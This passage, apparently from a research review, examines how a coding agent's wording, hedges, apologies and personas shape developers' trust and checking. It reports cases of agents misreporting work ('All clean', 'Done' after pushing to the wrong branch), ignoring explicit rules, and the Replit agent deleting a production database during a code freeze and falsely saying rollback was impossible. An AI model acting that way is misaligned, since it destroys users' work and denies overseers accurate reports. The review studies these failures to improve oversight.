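*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of the pronoun "I" in an experiment with 2,165 US adults. Participants clicked a button to put 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medication, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. The answers opened with "Here's what I found" for some participants and "Here's what the system found" for others, and were otherwise the same. Some participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud.

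After each answer, participants rated its accuracy, rated how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it against other sources. At the end, they rated the system's trustworthiness and human-likeness. Overall, the pronoun had no significant effect on any of these ratings. The voice did raise perceived human-likeness and accuracy, so the experiment could detect the effect of a cue.

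Participants who saw the system as more human-like also trusted it more. That fits the previous section's account, in which wording can make a system seem more human-like and so increase trust, but here the pronoun did not make the system seem more human-like.

The pronoun did matter for two of the five topics, in opposite directions. With "I", participants rated the medication answers as more accurate and less risky, and the career answers as less accurate and riskier. Only the effect that favoured "I" appears in the abstract. Part of the contrast is arithmetic, because the analysis compared each topic's effect with the average across all five, so an above-average effect for one topic requires a below-average effect for at least one other. The average effect was close to zero, so the two results probably reflect real shifts in how people rated those answers. But nobody predicted them, and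 there is no obvious reason why "I" would improve ratings for medication and lower them for careers, so they give no basis for guessing what effect "I" would have in a report about code.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues that found an effect of grammatical person. People's reliance on an AI named ShapeBot depended on whether it expressed its confidence as "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks". Their reliance also depended on whether the wording was "thinks" or "knows", but that difference changes the claim itself.

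"The system found" still names an actor. Tool-like output usually leaves the actor out, as in "31 tests passed". Cohn and colleagues didn't test that kind of wording, and its effect could be larger. Even so, a single pronoun is probably too weak a cue to change how people see a system. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) found that a human-like writing style as a whole did make an AI seem more human-like.

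Making a system seem more human-like doesn't necessarily make it seem more capable. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), about 2,400 participants rated the most human-like version of a chatbot as more human-like than the plainest version, but not as more competent or intelligent. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured behavior and found no significant difference in how much people relied on human-like and standard panels of AI advisers. These results suggest that if a developer opens fewer diffs because she thinks the agent is good at its job, the agent's use of "I" contributes little to that belief.

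### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues gave 404 US crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. These answers were collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four were right and four were wrong.

One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group worked without AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

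| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Intention to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The first-person group agreed with the AI significantly less and got significantly more answers right than the group that saw no hedges. The impersonal group also agreed less and got more answers right, but these differences were smaller and not significant.

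These results show that first-person wording does not always lower scrutiny. People who read the first-person, conversational phrase "I'm not sure, but" accepted fewer wrong answers. They also agreed with the AI slightly less than people who read the impersonal wording. Participants rated the search engine as about equally human-like in all three versions, so how human it seemed can't easily explain the difference in their behavior.

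The study doesn't show that a first-person hedge works better than an impersonal one. Agreement in the two groups differed by 2.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 3,600 independent judgements in each group, and each group made fewer than 760. The only significant difference between the two hedged versions was that people were less willing to use the system that said "I'm not sure".

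Looking at hedged and unhedged answers separately makes the picture more interesting. Because the questions had only two possible answers, the accuracy figures that Kim and colleagues report convert directly into overreliance and underreliance:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 56.4% | 7.8% |
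| First-person group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 16.9% |

On wrong answers, the impersonal hedge ("It's not clear") cut acceptance by about 15 points, compared with 8 for the first-person hedge ("I'm not sure"), but it also led people to reject more correct answers. The first-person group was already more cautious about answers with no hedge. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people doubt the system, while "It's not clear" made them doubt the particular answer.

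Participants' explanations fit that reading. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed its limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. This part of the analysis was exploratory and the estimates are imprecise, so the reading remains a hypothesis. If it holds for coding agents, "I'm not sure about this fix" would make a developer warier of the agent in general, while "The reload case is untested" would lead her to check that case. Some rules for tool-like output ban both hedging and "I", and would remove both sentences.

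Kim and colleagues also found that participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source. Cohn and colleagues measured checking only by asking participants whether they would do it, so their null result concerns intentions rather than behavior.

### Hedges in real conversations

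Outside the laboratory, the wording of an answer only weakly predicts what users do next. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI assistant's answer and the user's next message, from conversations between 2023 and 2025. A language model labelled users' messages as checking if they asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and as challenging if they disputed the answer or offered a correction. Any other message that continued from a checkable answer counted as accepting.

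Users checked or challenged 28.7% of checkable answers. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher than after other answers, with topic, length and model held constant. For example, a 10% increase would raise the ratio from 10 checked answers per 100 accepted to 11 per 100. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher.

In technical help, the category closest to coding, when the assistant expressed uncertainty, users did 8% more checking relative to accepting and 14% less challenging. Hedges may have changed the kind of scrutiny more than the amount. A developer who reads "this might be a caching problem" can naturally ask whether it is, but has no definite claim to dispute.

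The study is observational and doesn't settle whether hedges cause checking. Assistants hedge more on hard questions, and users may check more on those questions whatever the wording. A user who ran the suggested code, found that it worked and moved on also counts as having accepted the answer. Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" is a poor check, since the answer comes from the same system. Still, if wording had a dominant effect on visible scrutiny, one would expect a stronger pattern.

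Biswas and Lin also tried to predict users' reactions from the features of an answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.551, while predictions from the opening topic, the user's intent and the position in the conversation scored 0.592. Scrutiny was also concentrated among some users. In conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users in the top tenth checked or challenged more than 70% of answers. As with delegation in Dizon and colleagues' experiment, much depends on the user and what they are trying to do.

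The other main finding concerns claims without evidence. Language that appealed to research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9% of checkable answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The automatic detector overcounted such language, but after correcting for that, there were still about 16 such answers for every one with an address. A coding agent makes a similar claim when it says "I verified the tests pass" without attaching the test output.

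### "I verified the tests pass"

A completion claim can contain several claims, some of which may be false even when others are true. "I verified the tests pass" implies that the tests ran, that they passed, and that they ran on the current code. To a trusting reader, it also implies that the fix works.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 339 claims that a user had disputed and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Several of their types of error correspond to parts of this sentence:

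| What the sentence implies | How it can fail | Disputed claims of this type |
|---|---|---|
| The tests ran | The report misstates what the agent did | 13 (3.8%) |
| The tests passed | The output doesn't show a pass | 21 (6.2%) |
| They ran on the current code | The result belongs to another version | 12 (3.5%) |
| The fix works | A real but limited check stands in for proof | 56 (16.5%) |

The most common type of error that users noticed, at 32.4%, was claiming that the whole job was complete when a required part was missing. Errors that are hard to notice would be left out, so the shares don't show how common each type is among all reports.

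In one case, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the line of output showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean". That line can appear even when the checker has found errors, and a later run did find a formatting error. In another case, an agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the real program, in a test that took 19 milliseconds. The agent said that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

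Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. When users did catch an error in a report, they needed a median of three further messages to deal with it.

Many of the misleading reports contained no "I". An agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests and pushing its changes to the wrong branch. Others reported "All changes are in place" and "All tasks complete". These phrases are as terse as a build tool's output, and removing first-person pronouns would not change them. They needed a limit on the claim, such as "225 tests passed; pushed to this branch; pull request not checked."

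Even an accurate report that tests passed may be weak evidence that the code is correct. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, so the AI often writes both the code and its tests. If the agent misunderstood a requirement, such as how a discount should work, it can build the same mistake into both, and the tests will pass. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent working from outdated information can report a task as done when it isn't, even though the report matches what the agent has seen. The paper recommends comparing the code before and after, reading the diff and rerunning the tests rather than relying on the agent's confidence.

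No published experiment seems to have tested whether "I verified the tests pass" leads developers to check less than "Tests pass". Kim and colleagues think the first person engages readers more and so strengthens whatever message it carries. If so, a first-person warning would make people more careful and a first-person assurance would make them less careful. This would reconcile their results with the worry about colleague-like agents. But Cohn and colleagues' "I found", a mildly reassuring message, had no effect on average.

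A proper test would measure how often developers accept faulty patches in each of the four cells in the top and bottom rows of the table at the start of this section. If the first person strengthens the message, "I" should raise acceptance for claims of success and lower it for expressions of doubt. If "I" makes people less critical in general, it should raise acceptance in both rows. Kim and colleagues' experiment covers only the bottom row, and its results are too imprecise to distinguish between these explanations.

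### From medical questions to code

The broad lesson that claims matter more than pronouns probably applies to code too, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine, but the effect sizes will probably differ.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, half of the AI's answers were wrong, so almost anything that made people agree with it less also made them more accurate. Suppose the AI adds a first-person hedge to 1,000 answers and people react as they did in the experiment. If half the answers are wrong, the hedge prevents about 42 mistakes and leads people to reject about 15 correct answers. If only 4% are wrong, it prevents about 3 mistakes and leads people to reject about 29 correct answers. An agent that is usually right therefore gains little from hedging at random. It needs to hedge mainly where it is likely to be wrong, or say what it hasn't checked.

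A developer who doubts an answer also has more options than the medical participants, who had to choose yes or no. She can read the diff or rerun the tests, and accept the patch if it is sound. A needless warning then takes a few minutes of her time but doesn't make her discard good work. These checks can also be more conclusive than a layperson's web search for medical facts. Wording might matter less when checking is that easy, because she has better evidence than the agent's tone. But checking a change across forty files is slow, and she may rely on the agent's report anyway.

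In the medical experiment, receiving an AI answer affected how often participants searched the internet more than the answer's wording did. Participants said they had searched for 93% of questions without AI, 19% with unhedged AI answers, and 27% with AI answers that used first-person hedges. The difference between hedged and unhedged answers was not significant. If developers behave similarly, they check less mainly because they receive a finished answer, and changing its wording can restore only a small part of the lost checking.

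Developers also read hundreds of reports from the same agent, while these participants saw eight or twenty answers. That familiarity changes how developers interpret an agent's phrasing. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game in which they could rely on an AI's answer or look it up later. They saw only the phrase introducing the answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I believe it's", and not the answer itself. They relied on a moderately confident phrase less when it came from an AI that usually sounded certain than from one that usually sounded unsure. A developer may therefore treat "I believe this fixes it" as a warning if her agent almost always says "I've fixed it", but learn very little from the phrase if the agent says "I believe" every time.

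The hedges in the medical experiment were the first words of a short answer, so readers were unlikely to miss them. A coding agent's report on a long task can run to dozens of lines, and a sentence such as "I didn't test the reload case" can't change what the developer does if she stops reading before she reaches it.

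## Apologies and admissions of fault

An apology comes after a mistake is found, while a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" comes before anyone knows whether the work is wrong. Suppose the agent's fix for the double discount turns out to charge returning customers full price. When the developer complains, the agent replies, "You're right, I made a mistake. I misread how the discount codes work. I'm so sorry. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again."

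This reply could reassure her enough that she checks the next change as lightly as the last one. It could also help her find what went wrong, but only a little.

### What the user can check

*Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. The agent's reply has four of them.

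| Part | Wording | What the developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | I made a mistake. | Whether the fault exists, by checking out as a returning customer |
| Cause | I misread how the discount codes work. | Whether the code handles discount codes wrongly |
| Regret | I'm so sorry. | Nothing |
| Promise | I'll make sure it doesn't happen again. | Whether anything in the project or the agent's settings has changed |

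The agent's admission adds little because the developer had already found the fault, and it may not confirm that she was right. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that language models often apologise superficially, or reverse a position, to satisfy a user who objects. An agent that behaves this way might have apologised for correct code too.

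The stated cause includes a claim about the code and one about the agent. The developer can read the code to check whether it mishandles discount codes, but she can't check whether "misreading" describes what happened inside the model, which wrote the explanation afterward.

The promise is the weakest part unless it is recorded or enforced outside the conversation. The model doesn't learn from being corrected. It can take the correction into account for the rest of the session, because the conversation is part of its input, but a new session normally starts without that text. A line in the instruction file that the agent loads at the start of each session could help keep the promise in later sessions, as could a test that fails if returning customers lose their discount or a permission rule that blocks the action.

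A saved instruction works only if the agent follows it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 38% of them, the agent had broken an explicit rule from the developer, sometimes after repeated objections. A test is a stronger safeguard than a saved instruction because it catches the fault whoever reintroduces it, provided that someone runs it and the agent doesn't disable it. A permission rule works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

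Problems tended to recur. After a session with such an episode, the next session in the same project contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Difficult projects and demanding developers would produce some of that pattern even if agents remembered everything, so the difference doesn't measure how often agents broke promises. Still, it gives developers reason to look for a new test or rule before believing that a fault won't return.

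In one sample message in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot apologises and promises that the mistake won't happen again. In another, it explains that a smudge on its cameras caused the error and that a staff member has cleaned the lens, which someone can check by inspecting it.

### Trust after an error

*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human while the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the adviser was more human-like, especially when participants were more uncertain. When the advisers also tried to repair trust as a person would, the differences between them largely disappeared.

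They called this "trust resilience", which makes it sound like a benefit even though the advice was getting worse. The people whose trust lasted longest were therefore the slowest to notice the decline. If the finding applied to coding agents, users would keep trusting a colleague-like agent for longer after an update had made it worse.

Trust may not hold up when an adviser makes mistakes, whether the adviser is a person or a machine. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. Participants guessed alone, saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, and then gave a final answer. The recommendations went from always right to always wrong. Trust fell differently depending on the adviser, but there was little evidence that it held up for any of them.

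Kox and colleagues' 2021 experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the words "I'm sorry". Sixty-six people, mostly students, played a game like a first-person shooter with a robot adviser that an experimenter secretly controlled. The robot's first warning was correct, but then it reported no enemies and one appeared. Every participant heard the robot admit that its advice had been wrong. Some also heard an explanation, some heard "I am really sorry", and some heard both.

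Kox and colleagues found that average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the error and recovered to 4.44 after the robot's message. The recovery was clearly significant only among people whose message included both regret and an explanation. It was borderline with regret alone (p = 0.056) and not significant without regret. The researchers conclude that expressing regret was crucial.

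The evidence for that is weak. Each group had only 14 to 18 people. By chance, those who heard both parts had lost more trust beforehand than those who heard only one, so they had more room to recover. They also ended with less trust than the people who heard neither part.

Participants' stated willingness to follow the robot's advice fell from 6.09 to 4.43 after the error, and neither an expression of regret nor an explanation made a significant difference. So the apology may have changed what people said about the robot but not their stated willingness to follow its advice. The experiment couldn't show whether an apology makes people miss the next error, because the robot's next piece of advice was correct in every group. A follow-up, *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022), found a benefit from apologising among civilians but not military participants.

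### Apology, denial and blame

The standard study comparing apologies with denials is about trust between people. Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the alleged reason was that she didn't know the tax rules, but a denial worked better when the alleged reason was dishonesty. People readily forgive one lapse of skill, but they take one dishonest act as a sign of character, so admitting to it damages trust more.

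Denial seems to work less well for machines. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a robot that denied its mistake caused more discomfort than one that apologised or offered compensation, whether it had failed in competence or integrity. Generally trusting people were also more receptive to apologies, so apologies may work best on the users who are already least inclined to check an agent's work.

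How an agent explains a failure can also affect how much trust it regains. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) found that people's view of a partner's ability, goodwill and integrity recovered when the partner explained a failure as an error, but only their view of its ability recovered when it explained the failure as a choice. Human and robot partners did equally well. A coding agent that ignored an instruction could say "I overlooked your instruction" or "I judged that your instruction didn't apply here". The first is likely to restore more trust, but the user may have no way to tell which is accurate.

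Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, found that human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, and machine-like agents by blaming outside circumstances. But the actual cause of a failure doesn't depend on the agent's persona. If a designer chose the explanation to suit the persona, the agent would sometimes blame a missing file when its own faulty edit broke a checkout page, and the developer would look in the wrong place.

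### After several mistakes

Apologies become less effective as mistakes are repeated. Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 people work with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied fault, explained itself or made a promise. After three mistakes, none of these strategies had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023). *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that the mistakes may have followed one another too quickly for trust to recover. Research summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) found that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

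Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 experiments with 3,763 participants that compared trying to repair trust with not trying. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood calls the effect too small to be practically meaningful and concludes that researchers need better methods (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

For someone supervising a coding agent, the weak effect is partly good, because a robot that has just failed three times should lose some trust. In the earlier checking example, reading a diff was worthwhile if the developer thought more than 3% of changes were wrong. If a bad patch raises her estimate from 2% to 5%, she starts reading diffs. If an apology lowers it back to 2%, she stops, which helps only if the agent has improved.

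### When language models apologise

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between pairs of apologies from a chatbot. A rote apology consisted of "I'm sorry" and the correction. An explanatory one added a cause, and an empathic one acknowledged the harm to the user. People generally preferred explanatory apologies, but favoured empathic ones after the chatbot had suggested stereotyped careers to a woman. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a citation.

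The chatbot's explanation for the invented citation was that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. That is also true of its correct citations, so the explanation doesn't help a reader decide which others to look up. The experiment shows which apologies people like, but every version included both an apology and a successful correction. Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants whether they would use or trust a chatbot again after each kind of mistake, but compared the answers by type of mistake, not by type of apology.

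*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found in records of real use that ChatGPT's apologies were the strongest positive predictor of students' continued engagement, and suggests that apologies restore trust. Another explanation is that ChatGPT tends to apologise just after a student objects, and a student who bothers to object is still engaged. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

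An experiment by Pareek and colleagues compared ways of repairing trust after an AI's failures. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that updating the model rebuilt trust best, while denial tended to deepen distrust. An update is at least a claim of change that the user can test.

Ufeoshi and colleagues asked whether a model's apology predicts its own behaviour. Between August and October 2026 they had pairs of identical models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers told the models what each had supposedly just done. Each model decided whether to apologise, saw the other's message, and then chose its next move. This is how often the first model cooperated when both had supposedly defected:

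| Model | After apologising | After not apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | Too few cases |
| Mistral Large 3 | 49% | 94% |

Cooperation was more likely after Claude apologised and less likely after Mistral did. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time and then cooperated, so their apologies gave the other player almost no information. The reasons models gave for apologising were no more reliable. When Mistral had supposedly defected against a cooperating partner and said it was apologising to "repair trust", both players still defected about half the time.

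In a second experiment, models could offer to compensate the other player by taking on some of its penalty. After a model had supposedly defected alone, mutual cooperation followed such offers for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not for Claude or Mistral.

These results suggest that users can't assume an apology from one model means the same thing as an apology from another. However, a move in a game is very different from a software patch, and Ufeoshi and colleagues treat the results as associations.

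No published experiment seems to have varied a coding agent's apology and then measured whether developers caught its next error. To test this, researchers would need to plant a second error after the apology. They would also need to compare an agent that had improved with one that had not, because renewed trust is a mistake only if the agent has not improved.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was running a 12-day coding experiment with the AI agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting software. The agent deleted his live production database even though he had declared a code freeze, which meant it was not supposed to change anything.

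The agent then wrote a long confession, saying it had "violated explicit instructions, destroyed months of work", Tom's Hardware reported. It later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when asked to rate how badly it had behaved, it answered 95 out of 100.

| The agent's account | What others established |
|---|---|
| It had deleted production data. | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this. |
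| A rollback was impossible, and every version of the database was gone. | Lemkin recovered the data and wrote that the rollback had worked. |
| It had panicked. | Nobody could check this. Masad's remedies addressed the agent's access to production data. |

The agent's admission was true, but its most important practical claim, that the platform couldn't roll back databases at all, was false. Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, show that the agent told him this. He thought the agent might have fabricated the answer or not known about the recovery options, according to Fortune (2025). If he had believed it and given up, he would have lost the data.

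In this case the agent overstated the damage. Harsh self-criticism from a language model is no evidence that its account is accurate, because the model has no job or reputation to protect. A confession like this can still seem credible because people rarely exaggerate their own guilt.

The company's response helped prevent a repeat, unlike the agent's explanation that it had "panicked." Masad announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and building a planning-only mode. NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and an investigation, and noted that one click could restore a project from backup. Customers can test whether the agent can still reach production data, and the separation applies to every later session regardless of what the agent says.

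Damage of this kind is rare in the logs Tang and colleagues studied. They judged it hard to reverse in 11 of the 16,118 episodes, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work. But the logs come from developers who made their sessions public. Vanlightly recounts that Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted another user's files a few days after the Replit incident.

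### An admission that says where to look

The strongest argument for admissions of fault is that agents rarely volunteer them. In the 1,504 episodes where Tang and colleagues could see how a problem ended, the agent corrected itself unprompted in about 45 and only after the developer objected in about 1,376. Agents did better with malformed commands and wrong file paths. They corrected about a fifth of the resolved cases themselves, probably because the computer returns an error message immediately. If so, giving agents more checks to run would produce more early admissions than training them to be contrite.

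In the discount example, "Sorry, I made a mistake" leaves the developer to find the fault. Suppose the agent has changed 40 files and each takes three minutes to read. If the fault could be in any of them, she will need about an hour on average to reach the right one. A more useful report would read:

"The last change to discount.py, line 42, removed the discount for returning customers. Twelve orders since 14:10 were charged full price. Reverting the last commit restores the old code but does not refund those orders."

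The user can open the file, revert the commit, and count the orders in the shop's records to check the agent's number. Starting the agent's message with "Sorry" would not remove any of these facts from it, although some rules for tool-like output forbid apologies.

Users also seem to value repair. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), compensation was the most effective response from a robot that repeatedly let people down. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is undoing the damage, but after a destructive action it should normally report what happened and wait for approval before attempting a repair. An agent that has misjudged what is recoverable, as Replit's did, could make things worse by trying to fix them.

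A precise admission can also lead users to check too little of the code. In the flight simulation described earlier, students with a computer aid missed many of the events that it failed to flag. Similarly, a developer who reads that the fault is on line 42 may correct that line and overlook a second fault in the same change. She would be more likely to look for other faults if the agent also said that nobody had rerun the checkout tests yet.

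## Names, personalities and teammate roles

A coding agent can have a name, a personality or a job title from its first message. These features make up its persona, a stable identity set by its instructions or interface. A developer who gets the discount fix from "Max, senior engineer" may expect a senior engineer's work. If Max's instructions also tell it to go ahead without asking, its work will change too, and it is then hard to tell whether the developer is responding to the character or to what the agent did.

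### Ways to give an agent a persona

A language model bases its reply on the text it receives. Besides the user's request, that text normally includes instructions from the company behind the product, and users can often add their own. Adding one line, such as "You are a cautious reviewer who points out risks", can change the replies without any retraining. A developer using a coding agent can put that line in the project's instruction file, next to the notes on how to run the tests.

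Some products offer preset personalities in their settings. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, list the ones OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 for ChatGPT, a general chatbot: Default, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Garg, M and DeLaPena (2026), in *Personality-Driven AI Agents*, wrote that existing coding agents had a uniform style of interaction, but in their experiment a text file was enough to change it.

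An agent's name, picture and job title may not be part of the model's input. If "Max" appears only at the top of the window, the name doesn't change the code the agent writes, so any effect on the developer's checking must come from her impression of the agent. If the instructions say "You are Max, a senior engineer", the model's output may change too.

| Part of the persona | Location | What it can change |
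|---|---|---|
| Personality | Instruction file or product setting | The agent's actions, its wording and the user's expectations |
| Name or job title given to the model | Instruction file | The agent's actions, its wording and the user's expectations |
| Name or job title only on display | Interface | The user's expectations |
| Avatar | Interface | The user's expectations |

### Three personalities in one coding agent

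Garg and colleagues recruited 14 software developers at a large technology company, who averaged 6.2 years of professional experience. Each developer worked with three versions of the same agent, in varying order. The task was refactoring, or making code easier to read and maintain without changing what it does. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so current agents may respond differently to the same instructions.

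The researchers built the personalities from five broad traits psychologists use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to worry). The "Cautious Guardian" scored the maximum on conscientiousness and high on neuroticism. The "Decision Builder" scored high on openness and extraversion and low on neuroticism. The baseline version had no personality instructions.

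| Average | Baseline | Cautious Guardian | Decision Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives proposed | 2.21 | 1.07 | 2.64 |
| Validation steps | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.86 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 3.07 | 6.79 | 2.71 |
| Trust rating | 3.43 | 3.93 | 3.36 |
| Spread of trust ratings (standard deviation) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.28 |
| Intention to adopt | 3.29 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| Developers who preferred it | 1 | 3 | 7 |

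Developers noticed the difference between the personalities. One said the Guardian "kept asking about risks and wanted to validate everything". But the three versions did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.27), helpfulness or any other outcome. With 14 people, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of around 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it doesn't show that developers trusted the three versions equally.

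Half the developers preferred the Decision Builder. Four of the 14 saw its confidence as reckless and lost trust in it, while three found the Guardian too thorough. Of the remaining developers, one preferred the baseline, one had no clear preference and two rated every version poorly.

The Decision Builder had the highest average for intention to adopt and the lowest for trust. These differences could be due to chance, but the combination is plausible because a developer may want an agent that proposes options and carries on with the task, and still think its work needs checking.

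Garg and colleagues conclude that conscientiousness produced more consistent trust, and they suggest moderate conscientiousness as a default. Their figures are weak support for either claim. Trust in the baseline version was slightly more consistent than trust in the Guardian. The Guardian also had the highest possible score for conscientiousness, so its results are of little use for judging a moderate level. The wider spread of opinion about the Decision Builder is more interesting, although a rough calculation puts it only on the border of statistical significance.

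All 42 sessions in this study ended with a successful refactoring and passing tests, so no developer had a chance to accept bad code unknowingly. The researchers also didn't count how often developers read the changes or ran anything themselves, so the results concern trust and preference rather than overreliance.

### Why the study can't separate style from conduct

Garg and colleagues published the full instruction files, which specify how each agent should work as well as its tone. The Decision Builder is instructed to propose two or three strategies, recommend one and take the initiative. The Guardian is instructed to propose a single low-risk approach, ask clarifying questions and wait for direction. When a developer asks for a smaller change, the Decision Builder is supposed to negotiate, while the Guardian is supposed to comply.

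The files also prescribe different answers when a developer asks a question that matters for oversight, namely how confident the agent is that the program still behaves as before. The Decision Builder should express confidence and suggest two or three ways to check, while the Guardian should add caveats and list four or five. A developer who checked more with the Guardian might be responding to its worried tone or working through a longer list.

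To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary wording and conduct independently. For the discount bug, the four versions could look like this:

| | Confident wording | Cautious wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs two checks | Both checks passed. The fix is sound. | Both checks passed. The fix could still be wrong. |
| Agent runs five checks | All five checks passed. The fix is sound. | All five checks passed. The fix could still be wrong. |

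Garg and colleagues compared conditions that appear to have differed in both the wording and the agent's work, which would make the two effects hard to separate. Separating them would require changing one while keeping the other the same.

A developer may be right to check less when the agent checks more. If an instruction to test thoroughly lowers the agent's error rate, she can skip more diffs and save time. But if a confident personality lowers only her estimate of that rate, skipping the same diffs can lose her more time to undetected errors than it saves, as in the earlier checking example.

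### Matching the agent's personality to the user's

If developers disagree about which personality is best, a product could give each developer a different one. Ju and Aral tested that idea with 1,258 people who made advertisements for a think tank. Each worked for up to 40 minutes with an AI agent that could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. The researchers randomly set each agent high or low on each of the five traits. A separate group of 1,168 people then rated the 7,266 ads.

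The largest effect involved extraverted people and conscientious agents. Agent conscientiousness was associated with worse ads for these users than for less extraverted ones, by 0.39 standard deviations. That figure compares people at opposite ends of the statistical model's 0 to 1 extraversion scale, so the difference between two typical users would be smaller. Conscientious people also did worse with agreeable agents, and neurotic people did worse with conscientious agents.

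Despite the paper's title, its three largest effects were losses. Every trait was set either high or low, so the experiment had no version without a personality. It can show that one personality suited certain people better than its opposite, but not that giving the agent a personality was an improvement.

Deference may explain the losses. Ju and Aral had a language model label the chat messages from the three worst pairings, and found that the agents questioned their partners slightly less and took direction slightly more than agents with the opposite trait. Surprisingly, these included conscientious agents, which one might expect to object more. But the Cautious Guardian's instructions also told it to comply readily with conservative requests. An agent with a careful personality may be cautious about its own changes and still go along with a user's bad plan.

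Participants' own ratings did not reliably show that anything was wrong. After correction for multiple comparisons, no pairing significantly affected how well people thought they and the agent had worked together, although the experiment may have been too small to detect modest differences. A developer who likes working with an agreeable agent may likewise be unable to tell which objections it failed to raise.

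These findings are limited as evidence about coding. Participants worked in October 2024 with GPT-4o, an older model, and didn't learn until afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI. Unlike code, the advertisements they made couldn't be checked with automated tests. Ju and Aral warn that the particular pairings may not carry over to coding.

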